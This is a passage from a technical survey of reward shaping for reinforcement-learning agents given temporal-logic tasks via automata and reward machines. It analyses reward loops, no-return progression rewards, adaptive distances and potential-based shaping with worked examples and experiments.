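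The next table compares three ways the robot can behave, with γ = 0.99. The run never ends, there is no separate reward for acceptance, and the potential-based column uses Φ = −d.

| Behaviour | Clipped progress reward | Undiscounted difference | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Step on and off a for ever | 50.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Stand on a for ever | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

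Under the undiscounted difference, looping earns about half as much as standing on a, since the robot spends only half its time in q1. Finishing earns more than either, because q2 has the highest potential and the automaton stays there. The reward left over from looping is therefore too small to make the robot loop in this example, and a penalty of about 0.005 per step would remove it. With potential-based shaping, all three behaviours earn the same extra reward, so any reward for the task itself determines which is best.

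The lingering bonus can still do harm when finishing is risky. Suppose a move from a to b succeeds with probability 0.4, and otherwise the robot falls into a ditch it cannot leave and the automaton returns to q0. The undiscounted difference gives this attempt an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Standing on a forever gives 0, so the robot does better to stay there, although the attempt is its only chance of completing the task. A task reward above 0.5 at acceptance would make the attempt the better choice in this case, but a smaller chance of success would require a larger reward. With potential-based shaping, any positive task reward is enough to make the attempt better than staying.

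In episodes of fixed length without discounting, the sum telescopes and only the first and last potentials count. The robot can then gain by ending the episode close to acceptance instead of taking a risk to reach it. Bacchiani proves that shaping based on distance to acceptance preserves the optimal policies in such episodes, with a potential that has one value at all successful endings and a single lower value at all unsuccessful ones. An unsuccessful run then earns the same total wherever it stops. Bacchiani expressly limits the result to this form of shaping and does not extend it to other rewards based on automaton distance, such as the clipped progress reward.

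### Comparison with the bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent received a reward for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away. The robot in the running example can also go back without penalty. The table compares the two, assuming, as in the previous section, that the bicycle's reward was proportional to how much closer it got to the goal.

| | Bicycle | Running example with clipped reward |
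|---|---|---|
| What earns the extra reward | Ground gained towards the goal | A transition to a smaller distance |
| What costs nothing | Riding away from the goal | Falling back from q1 to q0 |
| One lap | 314 metres, of which about 100 count | Two steps, with a reward of 1 |
| Laps that earn as much as finishing, without discounting | Ten | Two |
| Where the loop lies | In the space the bicycle moves through | In the automaton and the environment together |

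The number of laps differs because the agents have different amounts of reward ahead of them. The bicycle agent had a long rewarded ride ahead, so circling earned less than riding on until it had completed many laps. The robot starts with only two rewards ahead of it, so looping earns more by the third lap. The bicycle agent may have circled because it could not yet ride straight, but the robot can step onto b at any time, so inability does not explain its looping. More training would help the bicycle agent find the straight ride but would only make the robot more certain to loop.

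The problem is also harder to notice with the robot than with the bicycle. An observer can see that a bicycle riding in circles isn't approaching its goal. The log of the robot's automaton transitions, however, contains frequent real advances, and its total progress reward keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the reward would conclude that training was going well.

The designer has a chance to find the loop before training begins, because an automaton has a finite set of states and transitions and the designer already has the complete graph. Nobody could have listed all the bicycle's circles, because its state consisted of continuous quantities such as position, direction and lean, and it could circle at many sizes and in many places.

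### Checking the automaton before training

For a clipped progress reward, a check on the graph takes five steps:

1. Remove every transition that requires a combination of labels that cannot occur in the environment.
2. Remove the states that the automaton can no longer reach from its start state.
3. Calculate the distance to acceptance of each remaining state, and then remove the accepting states.
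4. Sort the other states into groups, placing two states in the same group if the automaton can get from each to the other.
5. Compare the distances within each group.

If a group contains two different distances, the automaton can go from the farther state to the nearer one and back again, and the agent collects the clipped reward on the way to the nearer state. If all the distances in a group are equal, no cycle within it earns any reward. The test doesn't require listing individual cycles, which can far outnumber the states. Standard algorithms find the groups in time proportional to the number of states and transitions. If the designer computes the rewards from the original graph, the comparison in step 5 should use the distances from that graph.

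The running example fails the test because q0 and q1 are in the same group but have different distances, 2 and 1. The task "visit a and visit b at some time" and Kwon and colleagues' task with coloured flags both pass, because neither automaton returns to a state it has left, so each state forms its own group.

If a reward also penalizes moves back, the designer has to add up the gains and losses around each cycle. Shortest-path methods already deal with this problem. If one treats reward as negative cost, a cycle with positive total undiscounted reward has negative cost, and an agent can lower its total cost without limit by repeating it. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, assume that every step has a positive cost because a cycle of zero or negative cost could trap their planner.

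With discounting, the designer can find an upper limit on what looping can earn by treating the automaton itself as a small decision problem, in which an agent may take any available transition at each step but must avoid acceptance. The limit is the agent's highest possible return from a clipped progress reward. Looping may earn less in the real environment, where the same transitions may take many steps. In the running example the limit is 50.25, and the robot can reach it because the squares are adjacent. The designer cannot tell from the limit whether finishing would earn more, because that depends on the distance the agent has to travel and the risks on the way.

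Shah and colleagues provide a precedent for searching an automaton before training, but their search finds cycles that a designer wants in an endless task, rather than cycles to avoid, as the check above does. Their method, CyclER, uses a depth-first search to list the paths from the start to an accepting state and the cycles between accepting states, leaving out any that contain a smaller cycle elsewhere. The agent then earns reward for progress along one of the listed routes, which the method chooses according to how far the agent got in the latest episode.

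If the graph passes the check, no loop of automaton states can earn reward under the clipped rule. If it fails, such a loop may exist, but the environment might not allow the agent to repeat it. The designer can then write a short script to test the cycle in simulation, or count during training how often the same automaton transition earns reward within one episode. In the running example, a second reward for moving from q0 to q1 means that the robot has completed the cycle once. An isolated repeat may be a genuine second attempt at the task, but if the count grows while the completion rate stays low, the agent has probably found a loop.

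### What agents have done in practice

Agents have learned to loop under hand-written rewards. Besides the bicycle, the best-known example is a boat-racing game that Clark and Amodei described in 2016. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the agent earned reward both for collecting items and for winning the race, and it circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly without finishing. The boat also had a way back without a penalty, because the items became available again.

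Direct evidence of looping is much scarcer for automata. A short search of preprints found no experiment that showed an agent learning to circle among automaton states for a progress reward. The closest measurement is Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiment, which gave a bonus only for forward moves, but their agent had no automaton and its failures may have had other causes. Hau and Abate describe looping among automaton states and guard against it.

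For comparison with their own method, Voloshin and colleagues trained an agent with a cost of 1 per step, reduced to 0.1 when it progresses to a new automaton state. They too warn that this reduction gives the agent an incentive to look for cycles and removes any guarantee that it will meet its specification, though the approach can work if the automaton has no cycles. If every change of automaton state counts as progress, an agent that switches between two states for ever incurs a cost of 0.1 per step, whereas one that has completed its task and rests in an accepting state incurs a cost of 1 per step.

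Their experiments do not report this behaviour, and it had little chance to occur in their tasks. In one task, modelled on the game Pacman, the agent must eventually collect food and always avoid a ghost. The automaton permanently records that the food has been collected, and meeting the ghost fails the task permanently. A second task requires the agent to stay in safe states, and a single violation also fails it permanently. The remaining tasks with rewards for automaton progress are patrols between an office and a coffee room, where the agent is meant to repeat the cycle. The agent with reduced costs did better on the Pacman task than the same agent without them, which fits the remark that such rewards can work where there are no harmful cycles.

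The tasks in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments have a similar bias. When the task is to reach a region before a deadline, the clock only moves forward. When it is to visit regions A, B and C in sequence, or to choose between two sequences that end at D, completed visits are never undone. Their task of visiting two regions repeatedly within five steps of each other seems more likely to allow loops, and Lavaei and colleagues' reward performed poorly on it. But with undiscounted returns, that reward gives every closed loop a total of zero. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the poor performance to local maxima, which are policies that no small change improves although better ones exist. On the task with two sequences, the same reward favours the one with fewer transitions, although obstacles make it the longer walk. An agent can therefore fail under an automaton-based reward for reasons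 other than looping.

At least one published specification would let an agent collect progress rewards by looping. Bacchiani adapts FrozenLake, a standard game where an agent crosses a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole, by adding a rule that if the agent ever steps on an activation square, it must later visit a reset square. Before the agent reaches the goal, the automaton can switch back and forth between a state in which the agent still has to visit a reset square and one in which it does not. If the goal and the reset square are in different places, the first state has a distance of 2 and the second a distance of 1. A clipped progress reward would give the agent 1 for each reset, and the agent could step on the activation square again to get the next one, without ever reaching the goal.

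This example also shows why the first step of the check matters. If the designer leaves in the impossible case where one square is both the goal and the reset square, the automaton can reach acceptance from either state in one transition. Both states then have distance 1, and the loop yields no reward. Lacerda and colleagues' difficulty weights would still make the two distances differ by about 0.58, because fewer combinations of labels complete the task when a reset is outstanding.

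Two more of the nine formulas that Bacchiani uses to train agents have a clause of the same form. In a version of the game Taxi, the agent must visit a particular location after a maintenance warning. In a grid with a moving enemy, the agent must eventually get away after coming close to the enemy. With a clipped progress reward, an agent could repeatedly earn reward under the second clause by approaching the enemy and retreating. Bacchiani's agents had no such incentive, because the experiments used potential-based shaping, a reward only at acceptance, or the original reward of each game.

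The absence of measured loops is weak evidence that they are rare in practice, because many test automata have no suitable cycle, and some experiments on automata that do have one use rewards that cancel around it. Bacchiani also examines 173 published formulas, 149 from the DeepLTL project and 24 from work on reward machines, to find out whether weakening a clause makes a valid experiment. The same formulas could show how often an agent would earn a clipped progress reward by going around a cycle. The running example would be enough to test this behaviour directly. At γ = 0.99, an agent that learns the best policy should loop if the completion bonus is 40 and finish if it is 60.

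## 2019 to 2025: paying only for progress that cannot be undone

A designer can remove the loop from the running example by rewarding only moves that the automaton can never undo, without working out how large a completion bonus to offer. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes introduced this rule for robot planning in 2015, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*. A revised 2019 version of the rule later became the basis of a reward for learning agents.

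### The progression function

Lacerda and colleagues wanted guarantees with a plain meaning, such as the expected time to finish a round of offices, so they added up rewards and costs without discounting. In an undiscounted sum, a cycle that pays anything at all makes the total infinite, and a planner cannot rank two policies that both earn an infinite amount. They therefore defined the progression from automaton state q to automaton state q′ as

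p(q, q′) = max(0, d(q) − d(q′)) if q′ directly follows q and the automaton can never get back from q′ to q,

p(q, q′) = 0 otherwise.

The first line contains the clipped progress reward. Lacerda and colleagues added the new part, the no-return condition, to keep their sums finite.

They also weighted the distance d by the difficulty of each transition. In 2015 the difficulty was 1 divided by the number of label sets that trigger the transition. The 2019 version uses the base-2 logarithm described earlier. With the two facts of the running example, reaching a has difficulty 1/2 by the old measure and 1 by the new one. If the designer adds eight more facts, a is true in 512 of the 1,024 label sets, so the old difficulty drops to 1/512 even though reaching a is no easier. The new difficulty is still 1.

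### Why no cycle can pay

If a transition from q to q′ lies on a cycle in the automaton, the rest of the cycle leads from q′ back to q, so the no-return condition fails and the transition gives no reward. A full lap of the cycle therefore earns zero reward, with or without discounting.

Infinite sums of rewards converge for the same reason. Once the automaton leaves q by a rewarded move, it can never return. An automaton with n states can therefore make at most n − 1 rewarded moves in a run of any length, and no single reward exceeds the largest distance. As Lacerda and colleagues put it, every infinite run ends up among states that can all reach one another, and from then on its progression is zero.

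The check in the previous section sorted the states into these same groups and looked for different distances within a group. The progression function rewards only moves from one group to another. If an automaton passes the check, the clipped reward also gives nothing for moves within a group, so the two rewards are identical. If it fails, the clipped reward is positive for some moves within a group, and the progression function removes only those rewards.

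A bounded total reward can still distort the agent's choices. Suppose the task is to visit b, but a robot that visits a first must then visit b, c and d in that order. The distance is 1 at the start, and visiting a irreversibly raises it to 3. A robot that goes straight to b earns 1, while one that visits a first isn't penalized for the setback and then earns 1 at each of b, c and d. With little discounting, the robot earns more by making its task longer, even though it never repeats a transition. Potential-based shaping would have penalized it by 2 for visiting a.

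### The running example without its loop

In the running example, the automaton can return from q1 to q0, so the move from q0 to q1 now gives no reward. The automaton cannot leave q2, so the move from q1 to q2 still gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, stepping on and off a forever earns 0 instead of 50.25, and finishing at once earns 0.99.

But a reward of 1 for entering q2 and nothing for anything else is the sparse reward the designer was trying to improve on. The reward for moving from q0 to q1 guided the agent but also made the loop possible, so removing it to stop the loop removed the guidance too.

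The loss can be much greater on a longer task. Suppose a robot must check five rooms in order, and an alarm sends it back to the beginning whenever it sounds before the fifth check. All the states before acceptance can then reach one another, so only the last room earns a reward. If that room's door is closed, the robot earns nothing for the four rooms it could have checked, which defeats the purpose of Lacerda and colleagues' function. Without the alarm, the robot would earn a reward at every room. Bacchiani's FrozenLake task would lose its intermediate rewards in the same way, since resets would earn nothing and only reaching the goal would earn a reward.

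The no-return condition also depends only on the automaton. If walls around a leave b as the only way out, the robot cannot return to q0, but the function still gives no reward for reaching a. A designer who knows about the walls can delete the return transition and restore the reward.

### Stopping short without looping

Lacerda and colleagues recognised that progression can conflict with completion even when no cycle yields reward. A policy that maximises progression may get close to acceptance with high probability but have no chance of reaching it. Suppose one route always takes the automaton from distance 2 to distance 1 and then reaches a dead end, while another completes the task with probability 0.3 and otherwise makes no progress. Without discounting, the first route yields a reward of 1 and the second yields 0.6 on average.

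Their planner avoids this choice by ranking three objectives. It first maximises the probability of completing the task, then uses progression to choose among the policies that tie, and considers cost last. The method needs a model of the environment that includes all the transition probabilities. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has no such model and maximises a single reward.

In a paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Kwon and colleagues used the progression function itself as that single reward. They showed that it can favour the wrong policy in a task where the agent must collect an orange and a blue flag while avoiding a yellow one. They compared three policies, with γ = 0.9 and at most 25 steps per episode.

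| Policy | Progression reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a blue flag on step 10, then run out of time | 0.39 | −1.15 |
| Collect the orange flag on step 16 and a blue one on step 20 | 0.34 | −1.33 |
| Touch the yellow flag on step 5, which ends the episode | 0 | −0.69 |

Each flag earns 1. The policy that stops after one flag has a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the policy that completes the task has a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.34. The reward for the second flag is discounted too much to make up for the six-step delay in reaching the first. No automaton state repeats here, so the plain clipped reward, without the no-return condition, would give the same figures.

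Raising the discount factor γ increases the return from looping, but it can correct this failure. In the flag task, completion is the better policy for any γ above about 0.915. At γ = 0.9, a small completion bonus of 0.35 is also enough. However, a γ close to 1 does not help in the dead-end example, where the agent stops short because finishing is risky.

### Penalties for waiting

The progression reward costs the agent nothing while it makes no progress. Kwon and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid reward, which charges the agent whenever the automaton stays in the same state:

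hybrid reward = −η d(q) if the automaton stays in q,

hybrid reward = (1 − η) p(q, q′) if it moves from q to q′.

The weight η lies between 0 and 1, and they set it to 0.1. Each step without a flag then carries a penalty of 0.2, and each step with one flag carries a penalty of 0.1. The best of the three policies is now to touch the yellow flag and fail, as the last column of the table shows.

Failing benefits the agent because it ends the episode and stops the penalties. The agent is penalised for four steps, then enters the trap state on the fifth without a penalty. The trap has distance 15, so remaining there would add a penalty of 1.5 per step. If the episode continued to its 25-step limit, this policy would earn about −8.5 and rank last. Lacerda and colleagues had described the same danger in planning, where a policy that only minimises cost will make the task impossible as soon as it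 can, if that has a lower cost than finishing.

Adjusting η does not solve the problem, because no value of η makes the policy that completes the task rank first. Kwon and colleagues note that the same policy still ranks first when η is larger. Below about 0.045, the policy that stops after one flag ranks first instead.

The hybrid reward can bring back the circling in the running example. It penalizes the robot only for staying in one automaton state, so a robot that keeps stepping on and off a square marked a avoids every penalty. Suppose the robot starts next to a square marked a that has no b beside it, and must cross 20 blank squares to reach an a with a b beside it. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, making the trip earns about −2.9, while stepping on and off the nearby a earns 0. The robot therefore does best by never finishing, although the cycle is not strictly a reward loop because it yields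 no positive reward.

### Raising distances during training

Because the fixed distances do not depend on the environment, Kwon and colleagues change them during training. They sort the automaton states into levels by distance, with the accepting states at level 0. After every N episodes, the training program measures how often the agent completes the task. If the rate is below a chosen threshold, it finds the lowest level that the current policy can reach and adds a constant θ to the distance of every state at that level or higher.

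Suppose the agent has learned to stop after one flag, and θ is 100. A state with one flag now has distance 101, the start has 102 and the trap has 115, while the accepting state keeps distance 0. The first flag still earns 1, because the distances before and after it rose by the same amount, but the second flag earns 101. The three policies now return 0.39, 13.85 and 0, so completing the task is best. For the hybrid reward, the program also divides η by θ at each update to keep the larger distances from producing overwhelming penalties. The returns are then −0.52, 12.97 and −0.35.

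The hybrid calculation assumes that the agent had been collecting one flag before the update, although the original hybrid reward favours the yellow flag. An agent that learns to touch the yellow flag needs three updates instead of one:

1. The program raises the distances of the start and the trap. The first flag now earns about 101, and the agent learns to stop after collecting it.
2. The program raises the one-flag states as well. Both flags now earn about 101, but stopping after one still leads by 39.1 to 34.4.
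3. The program raises the same states again. The second flag now earns about 201, and completing the task leads by 47.9 to 39.1.

A single update would also stop the circling under the hybrid reward, because the trip to the distant pair of squares would then end in a reward of about 101.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) state a guarantee for these updates in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robotic Tasks*, a version of the paper for roboticists. After finitely many updates, some optimal policy for the adapted reward reaches the best level any policy can reach. They argue that an update leaves the return of the current best policy unchanged, because all the states that policy visits move up together. A policy that crosses into a better level earns θ more, so if θ is large enough, its return exceeds that of the current best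 policy. Finitely many updates are enough because there are only finitely many levels.

How large θ must be depends on quantities that the designer does not know. If the current policy leads by σ, the better policy follows its successful path with probability p, and episodes last H steps, the proof requires

θ > σ / (p γᴴ⁻¹).

With γ = 0.9 and 25 steps, a path that is certain to succeed needs a θ of about 12.5 times the lead. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it needs a θ of about 23,000 times the lead, and a path that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs a θ 100 times larger than that. These are worst cases, in which the crossing comes on the last step. The proof assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for each version of the reward before the next update, which a learning algorithm may fail to do.

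Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee does not ensure that a policy completes the task reliably. A policy's level is the best one it has any chance of reaching, so a policy that completes the task once in a hundred runs ranks as high as one that always completes it. Lacerda and colleagues' planner instead maximises the probability of completion.

The proof is also weak when the automaton can go back. It assumes that crossing into a better level earns θ more after an update, but the updated reward keeps the no-return condition, so a reversible move still earns nothing. If b is behind a locked door in the running example, the best the robot can do is stand on a. Every policy then earns 0 however often the program updates the distances, and the theorem holds only because all policies tie. If there is also a one-way route that makes less progress but earns some reward, and the robot has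 time either to take it or to reach a but not both, the robot will take that route after every update and the theorem fails.

### Experiments

Kwon and colleagues tested the adaptive rewards in four simulated worlds:

- **Office world:** a 12-by-9 grid where the agent collects coffee and mail, in either order, and delivers them to an office without hitting obstacles.
- **Taxi world:** a 5-by-5 grid where the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off at one of four destinations.
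- **Water world:** a box of moving balls, where the agent must touch red and then green without touching other colours, and then touch blue.
- **HalfCheetah:** a two-legged running robot with six joints, which must pass a series of locations and reach the farthest of five.

Each world had a deterministic version, a version with noise in the agent's actions, and an infeasible version, where for instance the office was blocked or the blue balls were missing. The baselines were three learning methods for reward machines with potential-based shaping, and the naive rule, which gives a clipped progress reward of 1. Kwon and colleagues ran each method ten times. At regular intervals they paused training and tested the current policy over five episodes, recording completion rate and a return that counted 1 for each sub-goal.

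In most of the deterministic worlds, agents with the adaptive rewards reached a completion rate of 1 and the maximum return. They generally learned faster than the baselines, and the adaptive hybrid reward did best overall. Noise lowered performance. The adaptive rewards had their largest advantage in the infeasible worlds, where the task could not be completed. Agents with these rewards completed more of the sub-goals there, while the baselines failed to learn effectively.

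The exception was the noisy office, where two of the reward-machine methods did better. Kwon and colleagues suspect that their agent settled for the nearer coffee machine, which left it a longer route to the mail and the office. If so, the agent made the same kind of mistake as the robot in the flag task, taking an early reward that left it worse placed to finish the job.

The scoring suited the adaptive rewards because both gave credit for sub-goals. Kwon and colleagues partly answer this objection with an additional experiment that gave the reward-machine methods an extra reward of 1 for each intermediate step. Those methods then did worse in both worlds tried, the deterministic office and taxi worlds. The experiment did not include infeasible worlds, where the scoring probably mattered most.

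We can't learn much about loops from these comparisons. As Kwon and colleagues describe them, the tasks are sequences of sub-goals, and the agent keeps each sub-goal it achieves unless a mistake ends the attempt. On such automata, the naive rule and the progression reward give rewards for the same transitions, so the no-return condition excludes none of them. The naive rule matched the adaptive rewards on HalfCheetah, where the sub-goals are equally far apart, and was usually the worst method elsewhere. Those differences come from the size of the rewards and from the updates.

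The case for the no-return condition therefore rests on the proof that no cycle can earn reward. This limits how much reward an agent can collect without finishing, but the limit may still exceed the reward for finishing, as in the flag task. In the running example, finishing earns the most, but the progression reward is the same as a reward of 1 at acceptance, so an agent trained with it should learn no faster than one trained without a progress reward.

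## 2019 onwards: potentials defined on automaton states

The no-return condition stopped the loop in the running example, but it also removed the reward for reaching a. With a potential, the designer can keep that reward and take it back when the robot leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so the designer only has to choose a number for each automaton state. The simplest choice is the negative of the state's distance to acceptance. From 2019, researchers at the University of Toronto calculated the numbers from the task's rewards instead. In their experiments, this sometimes sped up learning and sometimes slowed it down.

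### The running example with a potential

Let Φ be −2 in q0, −1 in q1 and 0 in q2, with γ = 0.99. The shaping reward for a move from q to q′ is 0.99Φ(q′) − Φ(q), which gives

stepping onto a: 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01,

stepping back off a: 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98,

moving from a to b: 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1.

One loop, onto a and off again, earns 1.01 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0398. This is positive, so the cycle is still a reward loop in the strict sense. But repeating it forever earns 0.0398/(1 − 0.99²) = 2, the same as finishing at once, which earns 1.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 2. A robot that never goes near a also earns 2, at 0.02 per step. The totals are equal because the discounted sum telescopes to −Φ(q0) whatever the robot does.

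Only the task's own reward can then separate these behaviours. If acceptance earns 1, finishing at once has a return of 2.99, finishing after one lap has 2.97, and looping forever has 2. Any positive reward for acceptance is enough, whereas the clipped reward needed a completion bonus above 48.75.

The equal totals are a drawback when the robot cannot finish. If b is behind a locked door, no policy earns the task reward, and every policy has a return of 2. The robot has no reason to go to a instead of staying where it is. A potential therefore gives no lasting incentive for the partial work that Lacerda and colleagues wanted from their security robots. This may also be why Kwon and colleagues' reward-machine baselines, which all used potential-based shaping, learned so little in worlds where the task was infeasible.

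### From formulas to reward machines

In 2017 and 2018, Alberto Camacho and others used the distance to acceptance, the smallest number of transitions to an accepting state, as a potential when planning in environments with a known model. In 2019, *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, turned to agents that learn without a model. It proposed the reward machine as a common format for tasks written in different languages, including regular expressions and several versions of temporal logic.

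The designer supplies a list of formulas, each with a reward. A program translates every formula into a finite automaton and runs the automata side by side as one combined machine. At each step the machine outputs the sum of the rewards for the formulas that the run so far satisfies. The number of states it needs is at most the product of the automata's sizes, so automata with three, four and five states give at most 60.

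This rule can reward one success many times. In the running example, the automaton stays in q2 after the robot has finished, and "eventually (a and next b)" remains true. The robot would therefore receive a reward of 1 for that formula on every later step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total would be 99, compared with 0.99 for a single reward. Camacho and colleagues avoid this in their coffee task by adding a clause to the formula, so that bringing the coffee to the office earns the reward only once.

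Toro Icarte and colleagues give reward machines terminal states, in which the episode ends. Their reward machine for a coffee-delivery task has one terminal state for a successful delivery and another for a broken decoration. A reward machine for an endless task has no terminal states and may contain a deliberate loop. In one of their tasks, the simulated robot HalfCheetah receives a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points. With their best method, the robot learned to complete nine laps, on average, within the 1,000-step limit.

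### Solving the machine as a small decision problem

Both papers calculate potentials by treating the reward machine itself as an MDP. In this small problem, the agent can choose at every step which facts become true, so each transition of the machine is an action that always succeeds. The program starts with a value of 0 for every state u and repeatedly applies the update

v(u) = max [ reward + γ v(next state) ],

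where the maximum is over all sets of facts. It stops when a full pass changes nothing. This procedure is value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP with a known model. It works here only for "simple" reward machines, in which every transition outputs a fixed number. HalfCheetah also incurs a penalty that depends on the forces in its joints, so the method does not apply to it.

For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the value is 1 when the robot has the coffee, because delivery is one transition away and gives a reward of 1. Without the coffee, the value is 0.9. Both terminal states have value 0 because the robot receives no reward after the episode ends.

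Both papers define the potential as the negative of these values, Φ = −v. One would expect Φ = v, since the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. The next table shows what the robot earns at each kind of step under the published sign and under the opposite one, including the task reward of 1 for delivery.

| Step | Φ = −v (both papers) | Φ = +v |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on without coffee | 0.09 | −0.09 |
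| Pick up the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Walk on with the coffee | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Deliver the coffee | 2.00 | 0 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Break a decoration with the coffee | 1.00 | −1.00 |

With the positive sign, the steps that complete the task earn 0 and all others earn less. With the published minus sign, picking up the coffee earns less than walking past it, and a robot without coffee earns most from breaking a decoration. Both papers explain the minus sign as an encouragement to move towards completion. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that each step of walking earns 0.10 with the coffee and 0.09 without it. But the robot gives up one reward of 0.09 when it picks up the coffee, which exactly cancels the gain, so walking about for ever earns a total of 0.9 in shaping reward whether or not it picks up the coffee.

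With shaping, as before it, the reward for delivery is the robot's only reason to avoid the decorations. Camacho and colleagues argue that the reward for breaking a decoration comes only once, while a robot that avoids decorations can go on accumulating reward. That is true of the individual rewards, but their discounted sums are equal, because rewards of 0.09 on every step add up to 0.9, the same as the reward for breaking a decoration at once.

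The optimal policies are therefore safe with either sign, but the sign affects the rewards the agent receives while its estimates are still poor. An agent that has not yet found the office gets 0.9 from the first decoration it steps on and 0 from the first coffee machine, so it has to learn from later steps that the coffee was worth more.

Another weakness of these values is that they barely distinguish q0 from q1 in the running example. At γ = 0.99 and with a reward of 1 for acceptance, value iteration gives 0.99 for q0, 1 for q1 and 0 for q2. Even with the positive sign, stepping onto a earns only 0.0099 more than staying off it, compared with 0.99 more under minus the distance. The gap is small because each transition in the machine counts as one step. If a robot needs 20 steps to reach the coffee and another 20 to reach the office, its true values are about 0.68 at the start and 0.83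 when it picks up the coffee, a gap 15 times as large as the machine's 0.01.

### Episodes that end early

All these totals apply to runs that either continue forever or end in a state with potential 0. With a time limit of N steps, the total also includes the remainder γᴺΦ(q), which depends on the automaton state q in which the run stops.

Suppose a designer uses the positive sign and calculates the potentials for a task reward of 2, but the actual reward is 1. At γ = 0.99, the potentials are 1.98, 2 and 0 for q0, q1 and q2. Without a time limit the mistake is harmless, because finishing at once scores −1.98 + 0.99 = −0.99, while looping forever scores −1.98.

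Now suppose every episode stops after 19 steps. A robot that steps on and off *a* is then in q1, and its remainder is 0.99¹⁹ × 2, or about 1.65. Its score is about −0.33, so looping scores higher than finishing. If the program sets the potential to 0 wherever the episode ends, the robot loses the remainder, looping scores −1.98 again, and finishing scores higher. Marek Grześ examined the requirement that the potential be 0 at the end of an episode in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

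The reversal depends on the potential being too high. Waiting on a until the time limit beats finishing only if γᴺ⁻¹Φ(q1) exceeds the task reward. With Φ(q1) = 2 and a task reward of 1, this holds for time limits of up to 69 steps. With the correct value of 1, it never holds for a limit longer than one step.

Using minus the distance as the potential is safer in this respect, because acceptance has the highest potential and an unfinished run ends with a negative remainder. After 19 steps of looping, the robot scores about 1.17, compared with 2.99 for finishing. Like the undiscounted difference, the remainder can still make the robot too cautious just before the cut, because a failed attempt to reach b leaves it further from acceptance than waiting on a does. If the final potential is 0, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

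A designer might still want to keep the remainder, because it gives credit for partial work, which a true potential does not. For example, when b is behind a locked door, a robot that ends the episode on a scores higher than one that never left its corner. A designer who keeps the remainder needs the caution just described.

The damage from a time limit also depends on how the learning algorithm handles the last step. If it assigns zero value to what follows the cutoff, the remainder counts in full. If it adds γ times its value estimate for the state at the cutoff, as it does after any other step, the cutoff only interrupts the collection of experience, and the guarantee for endless runs still applies.

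Failure ends episodes early too. Toro Icarte and colleagues regret that a robot earns 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, and explain that they cannot give good and bad endings different potentials because the theorem requires the same potential in all terminal states. The flag task shows why the potentials must match. Its trap has distance 15, so a designer might give it a potential of −15. At γ = 0.99, an agent that falls in from a state with potential −1 loses 13.85. If the run continues in the trap, the agent gets 0.15 on every step, and over an endless run these rewards offset the loss and leave the usual total of 1. If the episode stops on entry, the agent never receives them, so it would refuse to attempt the last flag unless it had about a 94% chance of success, even if waiting could never complete the task.

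### Experiments with and without shaping

To measure the effect of shaping, Camacho and colleagues combined it with QRM, an algorithm that keeps a separate table of value estimates for each state of the reward machine. After each step, QRM works out what the machine would have output from each state and updates all the tables. A robot that walks into the office without coffee therefore also learns how to get there when it has coffee.

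Camacho and colleagues used three environments: the office grid, a grid modelled on the game Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes objects, and WaterWorld, the box of moving balls. In each, the agent alternated between several tasks and earned a reward of 1 only when it completed a task. They ran every method 30 times per environment, with γ = 0.9. Shaping significantly improved QRM in both grids. It did not help in WaterWorld, the only environment where they used a neural network instead of tables. They called this result counter-intuitive and left it for future research.

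Toro Icarte and colleagues later repeated the comparison with more methods. They tested ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP, CRM, and HRM. CRM shares experience between machine states, as QRM does, but learns a single value function. HRM, a hierarchical method, trains a separate policy, called an option, for each move between two machine states, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options.

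In the two grids, shaping improved Q-learning and CRM but not HRM. On the office tasks, where each method had 60 runs, it made HRM worse. In the box of moving balls, where the agent learned ten tasks together, shaping made every method worse. CRM without shaping reached the best policies in nearly all the experiments, so sharing experience between machine states was more dependable than shaping.

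Toro Icarte and colleagues were unsure why shaping harmed HRM. Early endings offer a possible explanation, if the shaped rewards also enter the training of the options. The option for fetching coffee ends when the robot picks up the coffee, and at that point the potential is −1 instead of 0. Without shaping, a robot that gets there on step k has a return of 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, from the bonus of 1 that HRM gives for the intended move. With shaping, it also collects 0.09 on each step before that, and its return is

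0.9 (1 − 0.9ᵏ⁻¹) + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹.

Getting the coffee on step 5 instead of step 10 then gains only 0.027, a tenth of the 0.27 it gained before shaping. The order of the routes is unchanged. Setting the final potential to 0 for each option would restore the full difference.

The mixed results for the other methods may have more to do with initial estimates than with guidance. Shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the initial estimates (Wiewiora's equivalence, which is exact for tables). Toro Icarte and colleagues set every initial estimate in the grids to 2, so the shaped agent on the coffee task learned like an unshaped one that started from 1.1 without the coffee and 1.0 with it. The true values cannot exceed 0.9 and 1, respectively, so shaping moved the estimates much closer to them. Potentials of the opposite sign would have been equivalent to starting at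 2.9 and 3.0, which might well have slowed these agents down, although the resulting rewards look more sensible step by step.
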